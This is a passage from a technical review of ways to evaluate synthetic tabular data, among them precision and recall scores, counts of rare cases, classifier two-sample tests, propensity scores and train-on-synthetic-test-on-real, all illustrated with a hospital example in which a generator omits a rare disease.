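This method is in some tension with an interest in rare cases. Alaa and colleagues write that their scores "do not count outliers", and a group that makes up 1% of the data and lies in a sparse region is an outlier at almost every level of α. They also suggest improving synthetic data by discarding records with low precision. A hospital that did this could easily discard the rare synthetic patients it most needed.

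These regions are hard to estimate, so Alaa and colleagues first train a neural network to map the data into a sphere. Some evaluators skip this step. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), which uses language models to design generators for tables, measures α-precision by distance from the centre of the real data. With only one centre, a synthetic patient halfway between two real groups can count as more typical than any real patient. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) still recommends the original scores for comparing patient characteristics in medical data that includes treatments.

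### Counting the rare cases

A hospital that knows about the rare disease can use a much simpler test, which is to look for patients with the disease in the synthetic records. If 1% of real patients have it, a generator that reproduces this rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of producing no such patients in 300 records. Finding none in 300 records is therefore fair evidence that the generator underproduces them. For 10,000 records, the full output of the omitting generator, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

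To detect that a group with share p is missing entirely, the test needs about 3/p records, so a group of 0.1% would need about 3,000. Detecting a shortage takes more records. A generator that produced the disease at half the correct rate would give about 50 cases in 10,000 records instead of 100, a gap far larger than chance would explain. In 300 records it would give one or two cases instead of three, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

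The count works so well because the hospital chose which group to check. A count easily reveals a small gap that would barely change recall or coverage, but only in a group that the evaluator has thought of and can recognize from the data. Recall and coverage measure gaps across the whole distribution, so nobody has to name a group first. A count also doesn't measure the quality of the rare records, so a generator that produced the same rare patient 100 times would pass.

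### Tests of the metrics themselves

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran the broadest test of these scores. They argue that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed, where "fidelity" covers precision and its relatives, and "diversity" covers recall and its relatives. They tested six pairs, including the three described above. The others are all variations on nearest-neighbour balls:

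- Precision cover and recall cover require a ball to contain several records from the other dataset, not just one.
- Symmetric precision and recall compute each score with balls around the real records and again with balls around the synthetic ones, then take the lower result.
- Probabilistic precision and recall replace the yes-or-no question of whether a record is inside a ball with a probability that falls with distance.

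Räisä and colleagues collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a small experiment with artificial data. In the simplest one, the real and synthetic data follow Gaussian distributions that differ only in their mean. Others change the spread, add an outlier, remove groups, or put the two datasets on nearby surfaces that never touch. Most use 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records, and many repeat the comparison in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

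A program decided whether each metric passed, based on averages over ten runs. The two main kinds of criterion covered behaviour and bounds. In a behaviour test where the mean shifted, for example, the score had to peak where the distributions matched and be at least 0.2 lower at both extremes. In a bounds test, where the correct score was 0 or 1, the metric had to come within 0.05 of it. A metric had to meet the criterion in every variation of an experiment. One further test checked whether scores stabilised by 1,000 records, and another checked whether they changed with a column's units.

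| Metric pair | Fidelity: behaviour (of 14) | Fidelity: bounds (of 13) | Diversity: behaviour (of 14) | Diversity: bounds (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Density and coverage | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
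| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Räisä and colleagues concluded from the poor results on bounds that none of the metrics they tested can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. In several 64-dimensional experiments, the best achievable integrated α-precision was around 0.5, a value that indicated bad data in lower dimensions. Density, which should be about 1, reached about 200 in some experiments.

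All twelve metrics failed the behaviour test for a large difference in one column among many identical ones. The real data was a standard Gaussian, and the synthetic data differed only in one column, whose mean was 6 instead of 0. The two datasets hardly overlapped in that column, so the correct score is near 0 however many identical columns the table has. Räisä and colleagues added as many as 1,000 identical columns, and none of the scores stayed constant. Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest, and they passed the bounds test because their scores were near 0 with both the fewest and the most columns.

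The metrics probably miss the fault because they rely on distances between whole records. With 1,000 identical columns, two real records are typically about 44.7 apart, and a real and a synthetic record are about 45.1 apart, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs. The column-by-column distances of the previous section would reveal the fault, since the KS distance for the shifted column is 0.997. An evaluator with a wide table therefore needs both kinds of metric.

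All twelve also failed to reliably distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, although most of these failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine. None gave the theoretically correct score of 0.2 for two overlapping cubes.

### Dropped groups and merged groups

The metrics did better in tests with missing groups. Räisä and colleagues generated real data in ten equal groups and removed up to nine of them from the synthetic data. When they removed the groups one at a time, four of the six diversity metrics passed: nearest-neighbour recall, coverage, symmetric recall and probabilistic recall. When they shrank nine groups at the same time, coverage, recall cover and probabilistic recall passed.

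But each of those groups was 10% of the data. To pass the one-at-a-time test, a metric only had to fall by 0.1 by the time about half of the data was missing. A metric could pass comfortably and still give the omitting generator a nearly perfect score.

In their mode-collapse check, the real data has two groups, and the synthetic data has one wide group that covers both. Despite the check's name, no group is missing, but as the real groups move apart, the generator produces more and more records in the empty space between them. If the groups were healthy and diabetic patients, the synthetic data would include patients with blood sugar levels that hardly anyone has. All six fidelity metrics passed because they fell as the gap widened. The six diversity metrics failed because none of them consistently held steady or fell. Räisä and colleagues would have accepted a steady diversity score, since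 the wide group does cover the real data, or a falling one, since it puts too few records where the real records are.

There is little evidence on how the metrics handle heavy-tailed data, where a few values are far larger than the rest. Räisä and colleagues repeated the shifted-mean experiment with an extra heavy-tailed column, and all twelve metrics still behaved correctly. However, that column had the same distribution in the real and synthetic data. The experiment therefore shows that a heavy tail does not stop the metrics from finding a fault elsewhere, but it did not test whether they would detect a generator that got the tail itself wrong.

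### Objections to the tests

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that artificial data is unrealistic. They reply that it lets them test one fault at a time and know the correct score, and that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a good reason to distrust the metrics in general, but some of the failures will not matter to everyone. For example, a hospital with a 20-column table need not worry much about how the metrics behave on a table with 1,000.

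Another objection is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. The benchmark's developers reply that every metric failed so many checks that a large share of them would have to be wrong. Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark and found some problems. Seven of the original results changed because the program did not fix its random seeds, and one of their own metrics failed a bounds test by scoring 0.947 where the minimum was 0.95. They also dispute a criterion that penalizes coverage for falling when a generator invents new groups. These corrections affect only a small part of the results. The new coverage score passed the merged-groups check that the six older diversity metrics had failed, but both new scores also failed the one-column check.

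The last objection is that a metric can be useful without being perfect, and that strict tests might lead reviewers to reject promising new metrics. Räisä and colleagues agree that a metric need not pass every test, but say users still need to know its flaws, because real data may combine several of the difficult features and any one of them could make the score uninformative. This seems right, and it means the choice of metric depends on which fault most concerns the evaluator. For missing, merged or invented groups, they suggest nearest-neighbour precision and probabilistic precision and recall.

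### Measures for extreme values

Researchers who generate synthetic data on floods, market crashes or power shortages have developed scores that evaluate only the tail of the distribution. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) surveys these scores. The simplest is the coverage rate (unrelated to Naeem's coverage), the share of synthetic records that meet a stated condition for being extreme, such as exceeding the real data's 99th percentile.

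This works well on the blood marker from the previous section. The real 99th percentile is about 3.3, so about 100 of 10,000 real patients exceed it, but only about 5 of the omitting generator's 10,000 patients do. The KS distance for the same data was no larger than chance would produce. If a generator produces too few values above the real 99th percentile, the gap between the real and synthetic cumulative shares there cannot exceed 0.01. Gu and colleagues recommend the KS test for extreme data partly for its sensitivity in the tails, but this limit makes that sensitivity doubtful.

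The correct coverage rate depends on what the generator is for. Gu and colleagues give an example in which 8 of 100 synthetic wind speeds exceed the 99th percentile, and they conclude that the model underrepresents extremes. That would be true if the generator were built to produce only extreme winds. If it were meant to imitate ordinary weather, 8% would be eight times the expected rate of 1%.

Other scores compare the size of extreme values in the real and synthetic data. One version of the Wasserstein distance uses only values above a threshold. Another score takes the top 10%, 5% or 1% of each dataset, pairs real and synthetic values by rank, starting with the largest, and averages the squared differences between their logarithms. The logarithms keep one very large value from dominating the result.

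Extremes can also occur together, as when a storm brings high winds and high waves. The extremal correlation is the probability that one variable is extreme given that the other is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises towards the maximum. Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute, because two variables that follow a joint normal distribution have an extremal correlation of 0 even when their ordinary correlation is 0.9. A generator that models wind and waves as jointly normal could match the correlation between them and still produce too few storms in which both are severe.

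### Scores averaged over subgroups

For tables, Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *DiffLTM*, propose a score that gives small groups the same weight as large ones. It builds on Shape, a common score that averages 1 minus the column distance over all columns. For Conditional Shape, the evaluator picks a value in one column, such as a particular occupation, and compares only the real and synthetic people with that value:

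S(j, a) = average over the other columns of 1 − TV(real, synthetic), among records with value a in column j

Conditional Shape averages S over all the values in a column, then over all columns. A version for rare values uses only those with a frequency below 5%.

On a US census dataset about health insurance, the generator TabCascade scored 98.0 out of 100 on Shape, 93.1 on Conditional Shape and 82.7 on the version of Conditional Shape for rare groups. Another generator, TabDiff, scored 99.7, 99.0 and 97.9. A developer who compared them only on Shape would see a gap of 1.7 points and miss the 15.2-point gap for rare groups.

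The score is undefined when the synthetic data contains nobody from a group, because there is nothing to compare. If the evaluator assigns such groups a score of 0, a generator that omits the rare disease correctly scores 0 for it. If the evaluator skips empty groups, the score does not reflect the omission. Bhatt and colleagues sometimes exclude the rarest values, which is understandable but leaves out the groups most likely to be missing from the synthetic data.

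Small groups also make the score noisy. Suppose a column has ten equally common categories, and the evaluator compares 100 real patients from a rare group with another 100 real patients from the same group. The expected total variation distance is about 0.17, so even perfect data would score about 0.83 on that column. With 10,000 patients in each set, it would score about 0.98. An evaluator needs to compare two real samples of the same size before deciding that a generator has failed a small group.

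All these measures require choosing the groups or thresholds in advance. Checking every group is possible to some extent. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) computes Coverage and Invented scores for every variable and every pair of variables. It finds that better Coverage tends to come with worse scores for invented values and average error. But a rare group may be a combination of three or more characteristics, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as characteristics are added.

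They also require real examples, which are scarce for these groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that minority groups may be harder to evaluate partly for this reason. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) divides patients by age, sex and ethnicity into 32 subgroups. If the hospital did the same with its 10,000 held-out records, the subgroups would average about 312 patients each, about three of whom would have the rare disease.

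## Classifiers that try to tell real from synthetic

Unlike counts and tail scores, a classifier can search the whole table for differences between real and synthetic records, with no group or threshold chosen in advance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the test in five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and label each one with its source.
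2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If both sets of records follow the same distribution, the accuracy should be 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n test records.

With 10,000 test records, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the data differ if accuracy exceeded about 50.8%.

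The test works with any number of columns, and accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance. The test needs few records when the two datasets differ greatly. With about 200 test images, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's neural network distinguished positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials.

### The highest possible accuracy

The best classifier assigns each kind of record to whichever source produces it more often. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, derive the accuracy of this classifier. For equal numbers of real and synthetic records, it is

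best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)) = ½ + ½ TV

where TV is the total variation distance, and p(x) and q(x) are the shares used to define it. The second form follows because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them.

A high accuracy is therefore more conclusive than a low one. An accuracy of 80% on a large test set means that the total variation distance is at least about 0.6, whatever classifier the evaluator used. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the distributions match, but it can also have other causes.

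### Weak classifiers

The most common classifier for tables is logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Evaluators call this version of the test logistic detection. The model can't use combinations of columns unless the evaluator adds them as interaction terms.

In the earlier surgery example, real patients have "yes" for both surgery and anaesthetic or for neither, while the two columns are independent in the synthetic data. Each column is half "yes" in both datasets, so logistic regression can't separate them by weighting the columns, and it scores 50%. A classifier that labelled a record synthetic whenever the columns disagreed would correctly label half of the synthetic records and all of the real ones. Its accuracy would be 75%, the highest possible for a total variation distance of 0.5.

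For numerical columns, logistic regression does little more than compare averages. If a generator doubled the spread of the blood marker without changing its mean, logistic regression would still do no better than chance at telling real records from synthetic ones.

Hudovernik and colleagues showed the problem on real tables. They split each table in half and treated one half as the output of a perfect generator. They then shuffled the values within each column of a copy of that half, which destroyed every relationship between columns. Logistic detection gave both versions the same score. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can use several columns together, identified the shuffled rows almost perfectly.

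For categorical data, logistic regression with all interactions up to order n is equivalent to comparing n-way tables, according to *Assessing, visualizing and improving the utility of synthetic data* (2021). A model with interactions between all pairs of columns would detect the surgery fault, but it would miss the fault in the three coin-flip columns from the section on distances, because every pair of those columns matches the real data.

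Weak classifiers are a problem for images too. Aczel and colleagues trained the same type of generator on 19 image collections and tested how well six classifiers could tell the generated images from real ones. Small networks were less accurate on the most complex collections, while larger ones stayed accurate. A network with about 11 million parameters, trained first on ImageNet and then on this task, was nearly perfect on most collections.

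A stronger classifier usually needs more training records, which leaves fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between the accuracy a classifier can reach and the evaluator's ability to distinguish that accuracy from chance.

### Sample size and rare groups

The generator that omits patients with the rare disease has a total variation distance of 0.01 from the real data, so no classifier can exceed 50.5% accuracy in telling the two apart. A classifier would reach that accuracy by labeling every patient with the rare disease real and everyone else synthetic.

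Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference:

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is the classifier's expected margin above 50%, n is the number of test records, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With ε = 0.005, 80% power requires about 62,000 test records. If the hospital pooled its held-out and synthetic records and tested on half of the 20,000, even the best classifier would have only about a 26% chance of revealing the omission.

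Much of the weakness comes from using accuracy. About 99.5% of the test records belong to common patients, on whom the classifier does barely better than guessing, and the noise from those guesses hides the rare group. The remaining 50 or so records belong to rare patients, and all of them are real. If the generator produced the disease at the correct rate, about half of the rare patients would be synthetic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting the records that the classifier labels most confidently, which could well reveal the missing group.

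### Propensity scores

Statisticians who produce synthetic versions of confidential data often use a variant that keeps the classifier's probabilities. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, fit a model to the pooled data and compute each record's propensity score p̂, the predicted probability that it is synthetic. The propensity score mean-squared error is

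pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

where N is the size of the pool and c is the synthetic share, usually ½. With equal shares, the result is 0 if the model can't tell the records apart at all and 0.25 if it separates them perfectly.

Unlike the accuracy test, this method makes predictions for the same records used to fit the model, so it finds some differences even when the synthetic data are perfect. Snoke and colleagues calculated the pMSE to expect in that case. For logistic regression with k coefficients (including the intercept) and N records in total, half real and half synthetic, it is (k − 1)/(8N). Dividing the observed pMSE by this value gives the pMSE ratio, which should be about 1 if the generator is correct.

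The ratio easily detects the omitting generator. With 10,000 original and 10,000 synthetic records and the disease column as the only predictor, the pMSE is about 0.00126. The expected value for a correct generator is 1/160,000, so the ratio is about 201.

The ratio falls as the evaluator adds columns that the generator reproduced correctly. It would be about 11 for a table of 20 columns, and about 2 if the model also included all 190 pairs. Both are far outside the range expected by chance, but an evaluator might still accept them. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) offers a rule of thumb, based on experience with many datasets, that ratios below 10 indicate useful results that agree well with the original data, and ratios below 30 generally indicate usable ones. By that rule, the hospital could use a table with no rare patients, and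 adding the pairs would improve the same table's rating.

The choice of model also matters. *Distributional comparison of synthesised and observed data*, part of the documentation for the R package synthpop, lists a decision tree as the default and logistic regression with pairs of columns as an option. The expected pMSE has no formula for trees, so the package estimates it by shuffling the labels, which the documentation warns can sometimes give misleading results.

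### Copied records

An exact copy of the original table has a pMSE of 0. Snoke and colleagues point out that this is not the goal, since synthetic data should come from the same distribution without having identical entries. A ratio far below 1 is therefore a warning sign. But the copying generator's expected ratio under logistic regression is 1, because its random redraws vary around the original table's averages exactly as a correct generator's output should.

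A classifier's accuracy on unseen records can reveal copying. If the synthetic table is an exact copy of the real one, randomly splitting the combined records puts many real records in the training set and their synthetic copies in the test set, or vice versa. Memorizing a training record then leads the classifier to mislabel the matching test record, so accuracy falls below 50%. Hudovernik and colleagues observed this drop on every table they tested. On most tables, accuracy also fell detectably when only a fairly small share of the records were copies.

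The usual score for logistic detection hides the drop. It starts from the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random synthetic record a higher chance of being synthetic than it gives a random real one. An AUC of ½ is chance. The score is

detection = 2 · max(AUC, ½) − 1

Any AUC below ½ counts as ½, so an exact copy has a detection score of 0, the best possible result. Hudovernik and colleagues confirmed that their copied tables received the top score in the common implementation.

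For the copying generator, the result depends on which real data the hospital uses. Consider a classifier that simply memorizes. It gives each test record the most common label among identical training records, and guesses if there are none or if there is a tie. Suppose no two real patients have identical records, and the hospital splits the pool in half:

| Real data in the pool | Accuracy of the memorizing classifier |
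|---|---|
| The generator's training data | about 39% |
| Held-out data | about 60% |
| Held-out data, after removing duplicate synthetic rows | 50% |

The 60% arises because the generator often draws the same patient twice, and the two draws, which have the same label, can land in different parts of the pool. Deduplication is a normal step in cleaning data, but here it would remove the only evidence. Ordinary classifiers memorize less than this one, so their results would be closer to 50% in all three cases.

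The Synthetic Data Vault (SDV), a toolkit for synthetic tables, still treats any AUC below ½ as ½, according to SDV's *Detection* page. It offers only logistic regression and a support vector classifier, and the page describes the metric as a beta version whose score depends heavily on the algorithm.

The Python package synthyverse uses XGBoost by default and returns the AUC unaltered. It trains the classifier on the generator's training data plus synthetic rows, and tests it on held-out data plus synthetic rows. A copied record in the test set therefore resembles a record that the classifier learned as real, which lowers the AUC. The code takes training rows from the top of the synthetic table and test rows from the bottom, so users need to supply enough synthetic rows to keep the two sets separate. With the hospital's 10,000 synthetic records, the same rows would be used for both, and a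 flexible classifier could recognize them even if the generator were perfect.

The quality package from MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data company, computes a cross-validated AUC for a classifier that tries to tell training records from synthetic ones, and syndat computes one for real and synthetic records. The overall score in NVIDIA's *Evaluation Report* combines five other metrics and includes no such classifier.

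### Harmless differences

A strong classifier can also make good data look bad. Suppose the hospital records the blood marker to one decimal place and a generator outputs it to six. A classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly from the extra digits, but a diagnostic model trained on the synthetic values would lose almost no accuracy.

| Difference from the real data | Best possible accuracy | Logistic regression, no interactions |
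|---|---|---|
| Rare patients missing | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Every blood marker value 0.127 too high | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Surgery and anaesthetic independent | 75% | 50% |
| Extra decimal places | nearly 100% | 50% |

The two harmless differences are easier to detect than the loss of every rare patient. An evaluator can remove the difference in decimal places by rounding the synthetic values before the test, but only if they notice it.

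Hudovernik and colleagues found a case like this in a table of Airbnb users. XGBoost distinguished the output of a generator called RCTGAN from real data with 98% accuracy. Yet the differences it detected did little harm when the output was used to train a model to predict whether users would book a trip. That model scored 0.70 on real users, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on real data and 0.5 for always giving the more common answer.

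Still, synthetic data that was easier to detect tended to train worse models. Across three datasets, the correlation between XGBoost's detection accuracy and the performance of models trained on the synthetic data was about −0.54. For logistic detection it was −0.46, a difference that could be due to chance.

Strong classifiers also make it hard to compare generators. In *XGenBoost* (2026), the detection scores for the generators CTGAN and TVAE are between 0.996 and 1.000 on three small tables, too close to tell which generator is worse, or by how much. Scores for one generator can also vary greatly between tables. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, scored 0.511 on measurements of beans and 0.929 on measurements of aircraft noise.

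### Explaining what gives the data away

Since the same accuracy can come from a serious fault or a harmless one, it helps to know which features the classifier used. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, apply standard methods for explaining models to a classifier that predicts the probability that a record is real:

- Permutation importance shuffles one column in the test data and measures how much the classifier's error rises.
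- A partial dependence plot sets a column to a chosen value in every record and averages the predictions. Averages well below ½ point to unrealistic values, and averages well above ½ point to values that the generator produces too rarely or never.
- Shapley values divide the prediction for a single record among its columns.
- Counterfactuals are the smallest changes that would make a synthetic record pass as real.

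For the generator that omits patients with the disease, the first two methods would give very different impressions. Shuffling the disease column could lower the best classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the column would look unimportant. The partial dependence plot would show a probability near 1 of being real for patients with the disease, because every such patient in the pool is real. This assumes that the classifier learned the pattern from about 50 examples.

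Explaining why a generator scored poorly can show its developer what to fix. On a film database, XGBoost distinguished the best generator's output from real data with 83% accuracy. Hudovernik and colleagues used partial dependence plots and found that the average ratings of synthetic films clustered too closely around 3.5.

Kapar and colleagues caution that explanations of an overfitted classifier describe noise. When columns are related, shuffling one at a time also creates impossible records, such as a patient who had an anaesthetic but no surgery. They suggest alternatives that vary a column only within realistic limits.

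### Language models as discriminators

An ordinary classifier has no information about what the columns mean, while a language model may have learned that a husband can't be unmarried. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) gave language models samples of 20 rows and asked whether each sample was real or synthetic. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both fairly small models, on two tables of US census data.

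On the Adult table, Gemini correctly labelled every sample in the tests of CTGAN and TVAE, while logistic regression was only 53.8% and 72.5% accurate, respectively. The comparison is unfair to logistic regression, which judged one row at a time. A majority vote over 20 rows would raise its 72.5% accuracy to about 99%, so Gemini's result for TVAE is not very impressive. The same vote would raise 53.8% only to about 63%, so Gemini seems to have used information in the CTGAN test that logistic regression missed.

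Gemini's explanations suggest that it noticed contradictions between columns. The Adult table records each person's education as both a name and a number, and each name has exactly one number. CTGAN and TVAE break this rule, for example by pairing "10th" grade with 4 instead of 6. In CTGAN's data, 4.5% of people are also listed as both never married and a husband. Logistic regression without interactions can't use these faults because each involves a pair of columns. XGBoost might have found them too, but Slokom and colleagues did not include it.

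Two human annotators noticed the same kinds of contradiction. Their combined score was 66.4%, the lower of their accuracy on real samples and their accuracy on synthetic ones.

The other results were much less encouraging. Llama labelled 98.3% of the Adult samples real and every sample from the other census table synthetic, so it was useless as a detector on both. The second table uses numeric codes in place of category names, but Gemini still labelled all of that table's samples correctly from the rows alone. When Slokom and colleagues added summary statistics for the full table, Gemini labelled every CTGAN sample real. An evaluator who had run only that version might have concluded that CTGAN's output was indistinguishable from real data. The models' stated confidence averaged between 82% and 99% whether or not they were right, so it did not help identify their mistakes.

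These figures are also imprecise. About 90% of the planned Adult queries failed, mostly because of usage limits, and each reported result for a model and generator is based on 8 to 12 samples. Twelve correct answers out of twelve are compatible with a true accuracy of about 78%. A sample of 20 rows is far too small to show whether a group that makes up 1% of the data is missing.

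## Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) is sensitive only to differences between real and synthetic records that affect a stated task. A classifier two-sample test is sensitive to any difference, including one that would never affect anyone who used the data.

Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed the method for synthetic intensive-care data, which is hard to judge by eye because the signals can look random to anyone but a doctor. It has five steps:

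1. Split the real data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the generator on the training part only.
3. Generate synthetic records with labels, the answers that a model should learn to predict.
4. Train a model on the synthetic records.
5. Score the model on the real test part.

The result needs a baseline, because a score of 0.88 could be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. For train on real, test on real (TRTR), the evaluator trains the same kind of model on the generator's training data and scores it on the same test records. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) follows this design, for example. Evaluators then report either a gap or a ratio:

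gap = TRTR − TSTR

ratio = TSTR / TRTR

Hyland and colleagues trained a GAN on four vital signs from the first four hours of 17,693 intensive-care stays. They then trained random forests to predict whether a vital sign would cross a critical threshold in the next hour. The table shows results for two of their seven tasks, each scored by AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC depends more on how well the model picks out the patients who have the event.

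| Event to predict | Score | TRTR | TSTR | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate below 70 | AUC | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Heart rate below 70 | AUPRC | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Arterial pressure above 110 | AUC | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Arterial pressure above 110 | AUPRC | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

For high arterial pressure, the synthetic data seems to preserve 91% of the performance measured by AUC, but 49% measured by AUPRC. The two figures differ partly because random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, so even a useless model would seem to preserve 52% of the performance. Random guessing gets an AUPRC of only about 0.05 on this task because the event is uncommon.

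TSTR is the most direct of the common scores for anyone who plans to train a model, because it measures how well a model trained on the synthetic data performs on real data. It needs no feature network or kernel, and a high score means the evaluator has already trained a model that works, at least on the task they chose.

### What the average hides

Suppose the hospital wants to predict whether a standard treatment will work. A model trained on real records is right for 95% of common patients and 90% of patients with the rare disease. A model trained on the omitting generator's records is right for 95% of common patients and 50% of rare ones, which is no better than flipping a coin. Their overall accuracies are:

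TRTR = 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 90% = 94.95%

TSTR = 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.55%

The gap is 0.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.996. With 2,000 test records, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.49 points, so the gap is smaller than one standard error.

| Test patients | Number | Correct, trained on real data | Correct, trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,980 | 1,881 | 1,881 |
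| Rare | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,899 | 1,891 |

Testing both models on the same patients removes some of the noise, but probably not enough. If the models gave different predictions for 3% of the common patients, the difference between their totals would still vary by about eight patients through chance alone, which is as large as the observed gap.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group reveals the fault even with only 20 patients in the rare group, because the gap for that group is 40 points and its standard error is about 13.

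If the rare disease is itself the label, the evaluator should report recall on that class, meaning the share of real cases that the model finds. This differs from a generator's recall because it measures the model under test. A model trained on data from the generator that omits the disease would learn to answer "no disease" for everyone, which would make it 99% accurate with a recall of 0.

Calibration is also worth checking. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. A model trained on data with no rare patients may be 95% confident about such patients and right about half of them. Averaging can hide this problem too, because across all patients the model's average confidence would be 95% and its accuracy 94.55%. The evaluator therefore has to check calibration within the rare group.

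In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) observed a similar pattern in Mexican Covid-19 records. They compared models trained on synthetic data generated by CTGAN with a model trained on real data. The synthetic-trained models did worse for most of the minority groups. Van Breugel and colleagues describe overall performance as comparable, which seems generous given that the synthetic-trained models had a typical AUC of 0.87 on this dataset, against 0.93 for the real-trained model.

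They also found that TSTR scores depend on chance in the generator's training. On a simple dataset of points in two rings, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.054 across 20 synthetic datasets, each from a separately trained copy of the same generator. An evaluator who wants to judge a generator, not just one batch of its output, should therefore train it several times.

Van Breugel and colleagues suggest publishing several such datasets, so that users can train a model on each and average the predictions. Averaging over 20 datasets raised the mean AUC across six tasks from 0.889 to 0.929, slightly above the 0.927 for real data. The averaged predictions were also better than those of the model trained on real data for minority groups in the Covid-19 data. They attribute the improvement to a steadying effect on the model, like that of other ways of enlarging a training set.

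### Test records that the generator has seen

TSTR can be far too high if the generator's training data includes the test records. Suppose the hospital forgets to split its data and tests on the same 10,000 patients whose records the copying generator samples. The model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the label of the most similar training record, and it is right for 80% of new patients. About 6,300 of the test patients appear in the synthetic data, and the classifier gets all of them right by finding their copies. If it gets 80% of the other 3,700 right, it scores 92.6%.

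Most generators copy much less than this, and logistic regression would gain far less from the copies because it can't memorize individual patients. Still, a TSTR score well above the TRTR score is a reason to check the train-test split.

Choosing among versions of a generator can cause a milder leak. Hyland and colleagues saved a synthetic dataset every 50 rounds of training, which gave them 20 to choose from. They chose by cross-validation on three of their seven tasks, so the other four were a fairer test of the choice. If they had picked the version with the best test score, luck would have inflated the result. If 20 equally good versions have scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of half a point, the best score will be about 0.9 points too high on average.

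People who receive only synthetic data can't run TSTR. They usually split the synthetic records into a training part and a test part, which van Breugel and colleagues show can badly overstate how well a model performs on real data. Averaged over five datasets, a model scored 0.84 on synthetic test records and 0.74 on real ones. On the two-rings data it scored 0.82 on synthetic records and 0.51 on real ones, barely better than chance. The synthetic scores are higher because the model learns the generator's mistakes and the test records contain the same mistakes.

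More complex generators can inflate accuracy on synthetic test data further. In an experiment with prostate cancer records, van Breugel and colleagues added layers to the generator. Accuracy on synthetic test records was higher with the deeper generator, while accuracy on real patients stayed about the same. Testing on the output of separately trained generators removed most of the inflation, and the average score fell to between 0.71 and 0.72, slightly below the true figure.

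### Training on real data and testing on synthetic data

Hyland and colleagues also proposed the reverse procedure, train on real, test on synthetic (TRTS). A high score means the synthetic records fit their labels. For example, a model trained on real digits classifies a synthetic image labelled "2" as a 2. On images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, TRTR was 0.991, TSTR 0.975 and TRTS 0.988.

TRTS does not detect missing groups, because a group that is absent from the synthetic data is also absent from the test. In the hospital example, the model trained on real data is right for 94.95% of held-out patients and 95% of synthetic patients from the generator that omits a group. The second score is slightly higher because the omitted patients are the hardest ones. A generator that produced only one clear image of each digit could score 100%. Hyland and colleagues preferred TSTR for this reason.

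The copying generator can score even higher on TRTS. If the hospital trains its model on the generator's training data, the model has already seen every synthetic test record, and a flexible model could get nearly all of them right. TRTS is more relevant when the synthetic data will be used as a test set.

Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Physiological Time Series Data*, combined the two scores for synthetic breathing signals, which they used to train detectors of sleep apnoea. They took the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers:

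T = 2 × TSTR × TRTS / (TSTR + TRTS)

This penalizes a generator that does badly on either score, but the omitting generator does well on both. Its T is 94.8%, compared with 94.95% for real data, so combining the scores more than halves a gap that was already too small to notice.

### Gains over existing real data

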